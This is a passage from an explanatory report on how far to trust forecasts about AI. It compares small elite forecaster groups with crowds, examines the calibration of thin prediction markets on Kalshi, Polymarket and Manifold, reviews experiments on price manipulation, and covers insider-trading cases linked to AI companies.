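| A few people, best recent record | 0.66 (five people) | 0.75 (three people) |
| A few people, best long-run record | 0.56 (seven people) | 0.75 (six people) |
| Everybody | 0.63 | 0.79 |

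Three economists with good recent records beat the whole panel by only about 5%. Trusting the single best economist was worse than averaging everybody. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, whom the *Wall Street Journal* named the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in the second half of 2005. In the next six months, his growth forecast ranked 34th and his inflation forecast 32nd. Using a small group is less vulnerable to this mistake because it only requires identifying several of the better economists.

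Five good forecasters did well among economists but badly on Metaculus, probably in large part because of timing. Economists in a survey all answer in the same round, whereas Metaculus scores forecasts over the whole period in which people are forecasting. Five good forecasters who answered in January and never updated are therefore compared in June with a crowd that has been reading the news. The Metaculus benchmark was also harder to beat because the community prediction is a median, while the economists' benchmark was a plain average, which a few extreme answers can distort.

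The records also differed, because an economist's record consists of the same forecast repeated every quarter, while reputation on Metaculus combined every subject on the site. Reputation depended on points that favoured early forecasts, so somebody who forecast late and accurately could lose reputation. New users started slightly below zero, so a low reputation might indicate a newcomer rather than a bad forecaster.

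Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, removed much of the timing problem. They used the first thirty forecasts on each question in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, provided that all thirty had arrived within two weeks. They then compared the top ten or twenty, chosen by various measures, with all thirty. Choosing people by their accuracy in the previous season was among the rules that helped most. As on Metaculus, the median of all thirty was harder to beat than the mean, and fewer of the selection rules beat it.

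Forecasters who were accurate in one season of that tournament tended to be accurate in the next, with a correlation of 0.70. The accuracy measure also rewarded answering many questions, so part of this correlation may reflect steady participation. Past accuracy had a correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, because chance strongly affects how any one forecast turns out. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) also found that crowds of higher-ranked forecasters did substantially better in a geopolitical tournament, and *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* found the same in fantasy soccer, where millions of people leave a long record of their choices.

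### How long a record has to be

A short record is a poor guide to skill. Suppose one forecaster always gives the best possible probability and another is typically 10 points off. The first will score 0.01 better on average. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that after N questions, luck can make the difference between their average scores vary by up to 0.1/√N. The variation is close to this limit when the events are near even odds.

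After 64 questions, luck can shift the difference between the two forecasters' scores by up to 0.0125, which is more than the gap in their skill, and the worse forecaster will be ahead about one time in five. It takes 400 questions for the gap to be twice as large as the effect of luck. Few people have answered 400 resolved questions about AI, so anyone who chooses people to forecast AI by their record is mostly relying on their record in politics and economics, and has to hope that the skill carries over.

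In *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), committees of AI forecasters chosen for their scores on one set of questions didn't reliably beat random committees of the same size on another set. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found, on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, that the best combinations were of programs that were accurate and made different mistakes. Ranking programs by individual score ignores whether their mistakes differ, so the top five on a leaderboard may all make the same ones. The same could happen with people who trained in the same forecasting group.

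### Small groups that work harder

In the comparison on Metaculus, the employee picked out good forecasters after the fact from people forecasting in their spare time. Organisations that recruit a small group can ask its members to spend more time on each question and keep their answers up to date.

*ForecastBench* (2024), a test that compares AI programs with people, collected forecasts from 500 members of the public, averaging 49 answers per question, and from 39 superforecasters, averaging only 8. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review that Metaculus published in May, the superforecasters ranked above the public's median. But they had nine days for their 20 questions, while the public had a one-hour survey, or about three minutes per question, so the superforecasters may have done better because of skill, effort or both. Which it was may not matter much to somebody deciding whether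 to trust a panel of eight, provided the panel put in the effort.

Metaculus selects a group of forecasters called Pros. On the leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, where higher scores are better, the Pros appear to score 36.0 and the community prediction 22.4. This large advantage contrasts with the earlier finding that the best five to thirty users rarely beat the full crowd. The Pros' extra effort is one likely reason. The comparison is imperfect because the Pros answered only some of the questions. Both scores are running averages over questions that humans and AI programs have both answered, so they may change as new results come in.

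### Yes-or-no questions and dates

Almost all this evidence about pool size comes from yes-or-no questions, most of which resolved within a year. Some questions in nikos's study may have run for up to four years, since only the first quarter of each question's life had to fit within twelve months. The evidence may not apply to questions that take decades to resolve or never do.

Many of the best-known AI forecasts are dates, and questions about dates attract fewer forecasters. In 2019 and 2020, the typical yes-or-no question on Metaculus had 75 forecasters, while the typical question about a date or quantity had 38. The Metaculus studies of pool size left out date and quantity questions, partly because they were hard to score from the site's public data. The economists' forecasts are the nearest substitute, but they concern quantities that people had measured for decades.

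Metaculus has compared its two aggregates on questions about AI. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the aggregate that gave more weight to people with good records had a Brier score of 0.182, against 0.207 for the community prediction. This advantage is much smaller than the one on the thirteen questions with year-old forecasts, and more believable. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, the community prediction did better, scoring 0.096 against 0.103 for the weighted aggregate. These scores work like a Brier score averaged over every possible cut-off, such as "by 2027" and "by 2028".

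The difference of 0.007 is small, and it may have arisen because the weighted aggregate pushes forecasts towards certainty, rather than because of who was chosen. Still, forecasters with good records had a visible advantage on yes-or-no questions about AI, but not on questions about dates. The evidence for preferring a date from five strong forecasters to one from a larger crowd therefore comes mostly from a different kind of question.

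## How accurate thinly traded markets are

The findings on pool size come from polls, but markets produce only offers and completed trades, which a website has to convert into a percentage. Different ways of doing this give nearly the same answer in a busy market but can differ by 20 percentage points or more in a thin one.

### What the displayed price means

Kalshi and Polymarket both use an order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell. A trader can post an offer at a chosen price and wait, or accept an existing one. The best bid is the highest price anyone will pay, the best offer is the lowest price at which anyone will sell, and the difference between them is the bid-offer gap.

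*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract that would pay $1 if US consumer prices rose by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the official figure came out, the best bid was 28 cents and the best offer was 32 cents. Kalshi displayed 28%, the price of the last trade, although the midpoint between the bid and the offer was 30%. Buying a single contract at the best offer would have changed the display to 32%, even if no one had learned anything new about inflation.

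A four-point gap between the best bid and the best offer does little harm, but a wide gap can make the midpoint misleading. If the best bid is 50 cents and the best offer is 80 cents, the midpoint implies a 65% chance, although nobody has offered to trade at 65 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 55% or 75% has no reason to accept either price. Such traders could post their own offers inside the gap, but many don't bother in a market that few people visit. *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets* (Hassoun, 2026) finds that moderate opinions are often missing from thin order books for this reason, which leaves an empty region around the midpoint. The 65% figure then means only that nobody watching wants to buy at 80 cents or sell at 50.

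Most Polymarket gaps are much smaller than that. Across 600 markets, *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found a typical gap of roughly two cents, or about 4% of the price, for contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents. For contracts below 10 cents, the gap was 13% to 18% of the price. That is less than a cent on a five-cent contract, but it matters more when the forecast is only 5%.

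### A program that always quotes a price

Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule, a kind of automated market maker, for thin markets. If the program has sold y Yes contracts and n No contracts, it sets the price of Yes, as a share of the payoff, at

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The operator chooses b, which controls how strongly the price reacts to each trade. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which b is 250 and winning contracts pay $100 in play money. A trader who buys 100 Yes contracts in a new market moves the price from $50 to $59.87 and pays about $55 per contract on average.

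By the same formula, raising the price from p to q costs b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) times the payoff. Traders in this example started with $10,000, so one who spent it all on a single new question could push the price from 50% to about 66%. With a b of 25, the same push would cost $1,000.

The operator pays for this convenience by covering the program's losses, which can reach b × ln 2 times the payoff, or about $17,300 of play money in the example. Starting from 50%, traders pay about (N − b × ln 2) times the payoff for a large number N of Yes contracts, and the program owes them N times the payoff if the event happens. A cautious operator will therefore choose a small b, which lets a single trader move the price a long way.

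Scoring-rule markets also make it hard to see how few people are trading, because they show a probability of 50% even with no traders, whereas an order book with no traders looks empty.

### Testing the two designs

Atanasov and colleagues report a randomised comparison from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that US intelligence funded between 2011 and 2015. The organisers assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to trade on the same 147 questions, either through an order book or with the scoring rule. A typical question had 80 traders in the order book and 74 in the scoring-rule market.

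The scoring-rule market had an average Brier score of 0.211, which was 14% better than the order book's 0.245. The difference was probably not luck (p = 0.024). These scores use a scale from 0 to 2, so on a yes-or-no question they are twice what they would be on the scale used in earlier sections.

The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders, as Hanson's theory predicts, but this evidence is weak. The correlation between the number of traders and the difference in scores was only 0.17, which explains about 3% of the variation. The traders had also chosen which questions to answer. And 90 traders is thin only by that tournament's standards, so the results don't show what happens with five or ten.

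The order book's accuracy varied more clearly with timing, lagging most when a question had just opened and almost catching up by the time it closed. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that traders didn't want to tie up money for months, so they posted few offers, which made the market less attractive to others. An automated market maker breaks that cycle because it is always available to trade with.

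In the following season, the choice of traders mattered more than the choice of system. The organisers compared the top 2% of forecasters from earlier seasons with a crowd more than three times as large on 136 questions.

| System | Small elite crowd | Larger ordinary crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring-rule market | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) |
| Team-based poll | 0.156 (139 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |

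The elite crowds scored about 20% better in both systems. The difference between markets and polls was small enough to be due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues also tested polls of only two of the ten elite teams, or 24 to 28 people. Their plain average scored 0.176, still far better than the whole ordinary crowd's 0.228 with the same method. These results are more favourable to small groups than the Metaculus experiment in the last section, where the best five to thirty users rarely beat the full crowd. The elite forecasters in the polls worked in teams and shared information, which probably helped, and the organisers chose them from thousands of people.

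An order book may be the wrong tool for a small group. Healy and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction markets*, ran laboratory markets with few traders and complex information, and found that an iterated poll, in which people answer repeatedly, beat the order book.

### Where the figure of 16 traders comes from

Manifold quotes Christiansen (2007), a study in *Prediction Markets*, in support of small markets. In the summer of 2006, Christiansen set up play-money markets, with no prizes, on rowing races, which had little press coverage and no recognised experts. In total, 183 people traded, and 38 markets had usable data. Nine of these had ten traders or fewer, seven had 11 to 15, ten had 16 to 20 and twelve had more.

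In the smallest markets, favourites won more often than their prices implied. This underconfidence was weaker with 11 to 15 traders and disappeared with 16 to 20, which is where the threshold comes from. Christiansen warned that the data were too few for definite conclusions. For example, when a crew priced at just over $95 out of $100 fell ill on the morning of its race and withdrew, that single result visibly distorted the calibration of the whole group of markets with more than 20 traders.

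The pricing software may explain much of the underconfidence. All the crews in a race started at the same price, and buying a share raised that crew's price by 10 cents. In one race with ten crews, five people made one purchase each, and the favourite rose from $10 to only $18.16. The traders may have been much more confident, but five small purchases couldn't move the price far enough to show it. If each share had moved the price by 50 cents, the threshold might have been lower than 16 traders. The threshold therefore depends partly on the software, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold in an order book.

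Manifold's own threshold of 10 to 20 traders is similar, but the results by trading volume are less reassuring. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* sorted markets by their total volume in mana, the site's play money. At the lowest volumes, prices were barely more accurate than always forecasting the base rate. Most of the improvement came with the first 1,000 mana, and accuracy stopped rising at about 10,000. The analyst had selected markets by their final number of traders and their lifespan, which nobody could have known when the forecasts were made. After a reader objected, the analyst decided to withdraw the analysis and redo it. The broad pattern is plausible, but the exact thresholds may change.

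### Busier markets are not always more accurate

The most careful test of whether prediction market prices improve as more people bet went against the idea. Supporters of these markets generally expect the improvement, and Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) presents it as something we know "from both theory and practice".

In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Tetlock (2008) found that prices in liquid markets on the exchange TradeSports were no better calibrated than prices in illiquid ones. This held whether liquidity was measured by the bid-offer gap, the volume of offers waiting in the order book or the amount already traded. Tetlock recorded prices about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. The contracts covered sports matches and daily movements in stock indices, so they all resolved within a day.

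The more liquid markets were also less informative in most of the tests. Tetlock counted a price as more informative the closer it was to 0 or 100, which is reasonable if liquid and illiquid markets are equally well calibrated. To separate cause from effect, he used changes in liquidity that came from trading on unrelated events, such as a baseball game played on the same day as a contract on the Dow Jones index. In a typical estimate for financial contracts, a price of 75 in a market with a two-point gap between buying and selling prices would have been 83 if the gap had been four points.

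Tetlock attributes this to the many people who post offers and forget that others may know more than they do. Suppose several traders have left offers to buy at 60 cents when bad news arrives. Better-informed traders sell to them at 60, and the price can't fall until those offers run out. The more of these offers there are, the more liquid the market looks and the more slowly it reacts. Offers accepted while news was coming out lost money on average, which supports this explanation.

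Tetlock left out markets with gaps of more than 10 points or almost no trading, reasoning that they had no well-established price to test. The results therefore apply only to markets that have such a price, and they don't show that a market with five traders is as accurate as one with five hundred.

The same limitation affects the best evidence on Kalshi. Bürgi and colleagues examined 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and sorted them into fifths by the total amount staked. They dropped contracts with less than $1,000 staked or a final gap of more than 20 cents. Among the rest, the thinnest tenth averaged about $1,200 staked and the busiest tenth about $526,000. The next table uses their fitted lines for the last price before closing.

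| Last price | How often the event happened, thinnest fifth | How often the event happened, busiest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 50 cents | 49.8% | 49.9% |
| 90 cents | 91.6% | 91.2% |

Trading volume changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Thinly and heavily traded markets both show the long-shot bias, in which contracts on unlikely events cost too much and contracts on likely ones too little. The bias was somewhat stronger in the thinnest markets. It is small in percentage points but large relative to the price of a long-shot contract. Across the whole sample, people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money.

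Bürgi and colleagues also found that makers, who post offers, had an average return of −10%, while takers, who accept them, averaged −31%. Their explanation is that people with stronger opinions are more willing to accept a poor price than to wait, and that traders in general slightly overestimate small probabilities. The last trade in a thin market may therefore reflect one impatient person's opinion. A market estimate of 4% for a dramatic event deserves particular scepticism.

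In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analyzed a large set of trades from Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices in political markets were too close to 50%. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it resolved had about an 83% chance of paying out. On Kalshi, the prices of large trades in political markets were further off than those of small trades. These results describe thin markets less well, because Le grouped trades by size rather than markets by volume, and most trades come from busy markets.

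Studies disagree on whether markets with wider bid-offer gaps are less accurate. Across 1,019 Polymarket markets, *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found better Brier scores where gaps were wider, and suggests that well-informed specialists dominate some niche markets. *OpenMarket* (2026) found the opposite for bitcoin contracts, with a Brier score of 0.162 when the gap was about one cent and 0.185 when it was wider. Neither comparison shows that the gap caused the difference, since some questions are harder than others.

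Comparisons of accuracy between exchanges are also hard to interpret, because the exchanges list different questions. Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* quotes their results: 93% of markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt limited how much each person could stake, so more money didn't guarantee better forecasts. But Polymarket's questions may have been harder.

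One possible reason for these mixed results is that accuracy depends on a few well-informed traders. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* summarises a study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts, in which about 3% of accounts made steady profits and were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The rest produced most of the trading volume without improving accuracy.

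If traders were a random draw from those accounts, a market with 16 traders would have a 61% chance of including none of the informed 3%, and a market with 100 would have about a 5% chance. But informed traders choose where to trade, and they may seek out a niche they know well or avoid it because there is too little money to win. A small market could therefore be excellent or useless, and you can't tell which from the number of traders.

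### Well calibrated on average, unreliable one at a time

Calibration describes a group of prices, and a group can be perfectly calibrated even when every price in it is far off. The Kalshi results therefore don't show that a price from a thinly traded market deserves as much trust as one from a busy market.

Suppose a hundred thin markets are all priced at 65%. On the best available evidence, half of the events have an 85% chance and the other half have a 45% chance, but nobody has done the research to tell them apart. About 65 of the events will happen, so the markets are perfectly calibrated, but each price is wrong by 20 points. The prices have an average Brier score of 0.228, where lower is better, while the best possible forecasts would have scored 0.188. A calibration chart wouldn't show these errors because they cancel out across the two halves.

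Prices in Manifold's least traded markets seem to add little information beyond the base rate. Christiansen's rowing markets were very well calibrated as a group, but in one with seven traders, the first trade raised the price of a crew not expected to win from $6.25 to $68.75, and the next twelve trades weren't enough to bring it back down.

Comparing markets on the same event gives a rough idea of how large such errors can be. Clinton and Huang found that prices for identical contracts diverged across exchanges. When two prices for one event differ by 15 points, at least one must be off by 7.5 points or more. Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket differed by that much on the Pentagon's declaration about Anthropic, although the two questions weren't quite identical.

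### How thin AI markets are

Trading in an AI market can be compared with what is typical across the exchanges. In Le's data, the median Kalshi contract had 47 trades over its life, and the median Polymarket contract on sports, politics or cryptocurrency had 390. In Bürgi and colleagues' sample, which excludes the smallest markets, half the contracts had less than about $9,000 staked. A market well below these levels is thin even for these exchanges, and the evidence on Kalshi's calibration doesn't cover markets with less than $1,000 staked.

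Total volume can mislead, however, because it includes every trade since the market opened. The offers in the order book are a better guide to how hard the current price is to move. In the Kalshi inflation market, a buyer would have needed about $3,370 to use up the offers at 32 and 33 cents. Polymarket's market on Anthropic's valuation was very thin by that measure, despite the attention it received, because $370 could move the price by 15 points. The Kalshi and Manifold markets on the company's dispute with the Pentagon were also very thin.

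Neither Le nor Bürgi and colleagues report calibration for AI markets separately. Le's comparison of Polymarket topics leaves out a large "Other" category, which includes technology launches. The most direct evidence comes from Manifold, which has 4,215 resolved markets under its AI tag. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* gave each topic a skill score, where 0 means no better than always forecasting that topic's base rate and 1 means perfect forecasts.

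| Topic on Manifold | Three days after opening | Halfway through | Three days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technical AI timelines | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI safety | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| US politics | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

AI markets on Manifold were less informative than political ones at first, but almost as informative by the end. About 32% of the AI markets resolved Yes, so always forecasting 32% would have given a Brier score of 0.217. The markets scored about 0.181 three days after opening and 0.079 three days before resolution. These figures have the same selection problem that led the analyst to withdraw the analysis, and they combine thin markets with busy ones. Even so, three days after opening, AI markets improved on the base rate's score by only about a sixth, and AI safety markets by about a ninth.

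## Whether one trader can move a price and keep it moved

A dollar was once enough to move many forecasts on Manifold by five percentage points. The site's automated market maker uses the constant-product rule, a simpler formula than Hanson's scoring rule. The program holds a reserve of y Yes shares and n No shares, and each share pays one unit of play money if its side wins. The price of Yes is

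n / (n + y)

When the program's reserves hold 1,000 Yes shares and 1,000 No shares, the price is 50%. Suppose a trader spends 105.5 units on Yes. The program turns this money into 105.5 Yes shares and 105.5 No shares, which is safe because exactly one share of each pair will pay out. It adds these to its reserves, then gives the trader Yes shares until the product of the two reserves is back at 1,000 × 1,000. The trader gets 201 Yes shares. The reserves are now 1,105.5 No and 904.5 Yes, so the price is 1,105.5 / 2,010, or 55%. In early 2024, 100 units of Manifold's play money cost a dollar, so raising the price from 50% to 55% would have cost about $1.06.

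If 50% was the right price, the trader's 201 shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the expected loss is only 5 units, or five cents. Whoever pushes the price back to 50% can expect to gain the same amount.

| Push from 50% to | Cost of the push | Expected loss, which is also the expected reward for undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $1.06 | $0.05 |
| 60% | $2.25 | $0.21 |
| 75% | $7.32 | $1.55 |
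| 90% | $20.00 | $6.67 |

Doubling a small push to the price roughly quadruples the reward for correcting it. Hanson's argument that manipulators attract better-informed traders is therefore much stronger for large pushes than for small ones, because few people will research a question to earn five cents.

### Pushing 817 markets at random

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether other traders reverse small price changes. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly chose whether to push the price up by 5 points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone in each of 817 Manifold markets. The markets had 27 traders on average, and AI was the most common topic, with 103 markets. They recorded the prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

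The pushes opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the two pushed groups. Other traders would have closed the gap if they had fully corrected the prices. The reversion is the share of the gap that they closed.

| Time since the push | Gap between the groups | 95% interval | Reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
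| 60 days | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |

More than half of the effect remained after two months, although each push was a single trade that cost at most $2. The last row includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where no effect could remain. Without them, the gap after 60 days was 5.9 points. Upward pushes seemed to persist slightly more than downward ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.124).

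These results contradict what most economists who had written on the subject believed. A widely cited 2004 review concluded that manipulation had little visible effect on prices after a short transition.

The pushes barely reduced the accuracy of the markets as a group. If the original prices were right, an error of 3.7 points (half the gap after a week) adds only about 0.001 to the average Brier score. The error matters more to a reader who quotes a single market, since 5 points can turn a 5% forecast into 10%.

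### Which markets recovered faster

Rasooly and Rozzi also compared how much prices had reverted after one week in different kinds of market. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the market feature had no effect.

| Feature | Reversion in markets with it | Reversion in other markets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
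| Metaculus had the same question | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Above the median number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Above the median number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Above the median total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, and one such result out of five comparisons isn't strong evidence. But all five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi had predicted. The features weren't assigned at random, so the price on a question that also appears on Metaculus may recover faster for some other reason, such as wider public interest.

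Total volume, which counts old trades as well as recent ones, was the least reliable guide. Having many traders also gave only limited protection. In the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), reversion after a week was only 37%.

### Why a push can stick

The predictions came from a mathematical model of traders with different opinions and limited money. Suppose somebody pushes the price from 50% to 55%. A trader who believes the chance is 70% sells some Yes shares, because they are now less of a bargain. One who believes it is 52% switches from Yes to No, and one who believes it is 30% buys more No. All three trades push the price down, so it should start to return toward 50%.

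After one trader pushes a price, it may not recover fully, even if nobody changes their mind. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders, each with 100 units of money and with opinions spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The market's trading program held reserves of 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares. On average, the traders undid only 40% of a 5-point push. They disliked risk, so they wouldn't bet everything they had to correct a small error. With 61 traders, there was more money to bet against the push, and the average rose to 82%.

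Pushes last longer if traders learn from the price. Suppose a trader would estimate 30% on their own but gives the market price a weight of 40%. At a price of 50%, they believe 38%. After a push to 55%, they believe 40%. The push raises their estimate by two points, so they bet less against it. In the simulation with 11 traders, a weight of 40% reduced reversion from 40% to 33%, and a weight of 80% reduced it to 16%. When all traders fully believed the price, nobody traded against the push and it lasted forever.

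Learning from prices is usually sensible, because a price often reflects something other people know, but a trader can't tell an informed bet from a random one. An independent estimate elsewhere makes it easier to tell them apart, which may explain why markets with a matching question on Metaculus recovered faster. Prior agreement also helped prices recover in the simulation, where 11 traders who all started out believing 50% undid 52% of the push.

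### The same test with real money

The use of play money could explain these results, although Manifold's users still had something to gain. At the time, they could turn their winnings into donations to charity, and the site ranked them by their profits.

In late 2024, Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at roughly one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of these markets, pushing prices up or down by 4 points. They chose 4 points instead of 5 because their first results were already circulating and they worried that a series of identical 5-point bets would look suspicious. The average trade cost $15.72 and the most expensive cost $175.

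In the cash markets, the gap between the groups fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, a reversion of about 42%. That looks faster than in the play-money markets, but the sample was small, and the 95% interval for the remaining gap was 1.8 to 7.5 points. The cash markets were also busier. Among markets with a trade in the previous day, reversion was 43% with cash and 51% with play money, so real money made no obvious difference. Manifold announced the end of its cash markets in February 2025, on the day the experiment was due to finish.

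### The markets that the experiment left out

The main experiment excluded markets with fewer than 10 traders and markets that did not resolve on an outside event by the end of 2025. Rasooly and Rozzi left out the small markets because people are less likely to rely on them, and the long ones because other sites have few like them. They acknowledged that very long markets may be relatively easy to manipulate.

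Both exclusions matter for AI forecasts. The experiment would have excluded a market on human extinction or on superintelligence by 2035 because of its date, and a niche market with seven traders on a question about an AI company because it had too few traders. Reversion was only 17% in markets below the median number of traders, and even those had at least ten. If this pattern holds in smaller markets, prices there recover even more slowly, but the experiment didn't test them.

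Rasooly and Rozzi also excluded markets where a 5-point push would have cost more than $2, so their results don't cover the Manifold markets that are most expensive to move. They expect that a push in a very large market might last longer, because it would cost more to undo and other traders would be more likely to think it came from somebody with information. Nobody has tested this at scale.

Rasooly and Rozzi made one trade in each market and then left. A determined manipulator could also trade again whenever the price began to recover, vary the size of the bets, or post comments that made the new price seem reasonable.

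### Markets that recovered within hours

Earlier studies mostly found that prices recover quickly. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The bets visibly changed the odds relative to those of similar horses. A few other bettors seemed to follow his bets, but the net effect was close to zero.

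At a racetrack, the odds depend on how much money is on each horse, so cancelling a bet removes its direct effect. Camerer's experiment shows that bettors as a group did not follow the false signal from the bets he cancelled, but it doesn't show that they would have corrected the odds if the money had stayed.

*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines two sudden falls in the price of contracts on George W. Bush's re-election on TradeSports, an exchange with more than $15 million of trading on the 2004 race. An attack in September lowered the price by 13 points, and it took about 45 minutes to recover. In the second attack, on 15 October, one trader's sales took the price from 54 to 10 within about three minutes. Three minutes after the sales ended, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level.

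Even a brief false price can be enough for a trader who wants a headline, because it only has to last until a journalist or blogger takes a screenshot. The October attack used about $20,000, and the *Wall Street Journal* and *Time* reported on it. Rhode and Strumpf point out that a full-page advertisement in the *Journal* would have cost $200,000.

Rhode and Strumpf also collected newspaper reports on election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party officials bet openly and often accused each other of rigging the odds. In presidential races, prices typically returned to their earlier range within a few days of an alleged attack. When state and city races were included, the price was still above its earlier range five days after an alleged attack by Democrats, which suggests that the effects lasted longer in the smaller races. The attacks were alleged, not proven, and some of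 the price changes may have been reactions to real news.

Useful evidence comes from an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of the researchers made 11 sets of trades, using a digit of the Dow Jones index to decide their direction. The trades totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets. The researcher traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and false prices had the best chance of lasting. Even so, half of the average effect on prices was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve.

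The Iowa market had two contracts on the same election, one on who would win the most votes and one on each candidate's vote share. Real news should have moved both prices. When the experimenter traded in only one contract, the price of the other hardly moved, so other traders had apparently not mistaken the trades for news.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. In an experiment reported in 2006, Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid some traders to raise the price. The other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market stayed as accurate as before. This fits Hanson and Oprea's later theory, in which traders adjust for the manipulation they expect. Another team then designed an experiment to favour the manipulators and found that determined, well-funded ones could ruin the price's accuracy. Rasooly and Rozzi note that laboratory traders are typically students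 betting on abstract questions, such as the number of balls in an urn, and that most laboratory studies involve only a handful of markets.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is how soon the bet pays out. A bettor who spots a mistake at the racetrack gets paid the same afternoon, while every market in the main Manifold experiment had at least a month to run. That can't be the whole explanation, because the first Iowa trades were made 110 days before the election.

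The size of the push probably matters too. A fall from 54 to 10 without any news looks absurd, and correcting it pays well. A rise from 50% to 55% could be an ordinary change of opinion. One blogger, with permission, spent about $2 in play money to push a Manifold market about a scandal involving the site's chief executive from 4% to 95%. The price was back at 4% within 40 minutes. But the Iowa pushes, which were small at around 2.5 cents on the contract for the winner, also disappeared overnight.

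The remaining differences are how many people were watching and what else they could consult. Iowa's presidential markets had about a thousand active traders, who could check the price against opinion polls and a second contract. Markets in the Manifold experiment averaged 27 traders, many of whom had probably stopped paying attention, and most of the markets had no matching question on Metaculus. Reversion also differed most between markets with and without recent trading, and between those with and without a matching Metaculus question. Attention and outside information therefore seem the best explanation of the conflicting results, though no experiment has varied them at random.

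By this reasoning, how long a wrong price lasts in an AI market should depend heavily on the question. Markets on which company has the best AI model are relatively well protected, because traders can check public rankings. Raab (2025) reports that traders were betting about $20 million a month on AI markets in August 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5, one day trader noticed that others were misreading an online ranking that seemed to favour the new model, bet against them, and made $10,000 in a few hours. Hanson's theory predicts this kind of correction. A market on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040 has no such ranking, and often has few active traders.

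People can disagree about how strongly other traders would resist even a large push. Someone who looked at Kalshi's market on a Mars colony by 2050 found that about $500 would briefly raise the price to 85%, and guessed that keeping it there for more than a few hours would take millions. That guess assumes that wealthy traders would notice and be willing to tie up their money for decades. In the Manifold experiment, most of a small push lasted a week with no spending after the first trade.

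### Insiders in AI markets

The clearest recent abuses in markets linked to AI companies involve insiders, who trade on secret information and usually push the price towards the truth. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023. Many were bets on the release dates of products such as Sora and GPT-5. Unusual Whales looked for signs such as new accounts and unusually large bets, so some of the 77 may have been lucky guesses.

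In May, US prosecutors charged a Google security engineer with using internal data to make $1.2 million on Polymarket. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that the bets were on which people Google users had searched for most in 2025, not on AI. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

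Suspicious trading extends well beyond technology. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites an estimate by Mitts and Ofir that traders made about $143 million in anomalous profits across Polymarket in two years. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market, brought in April 2026 against a soldier who had allegedly bet on a secret operation in Venezuela.

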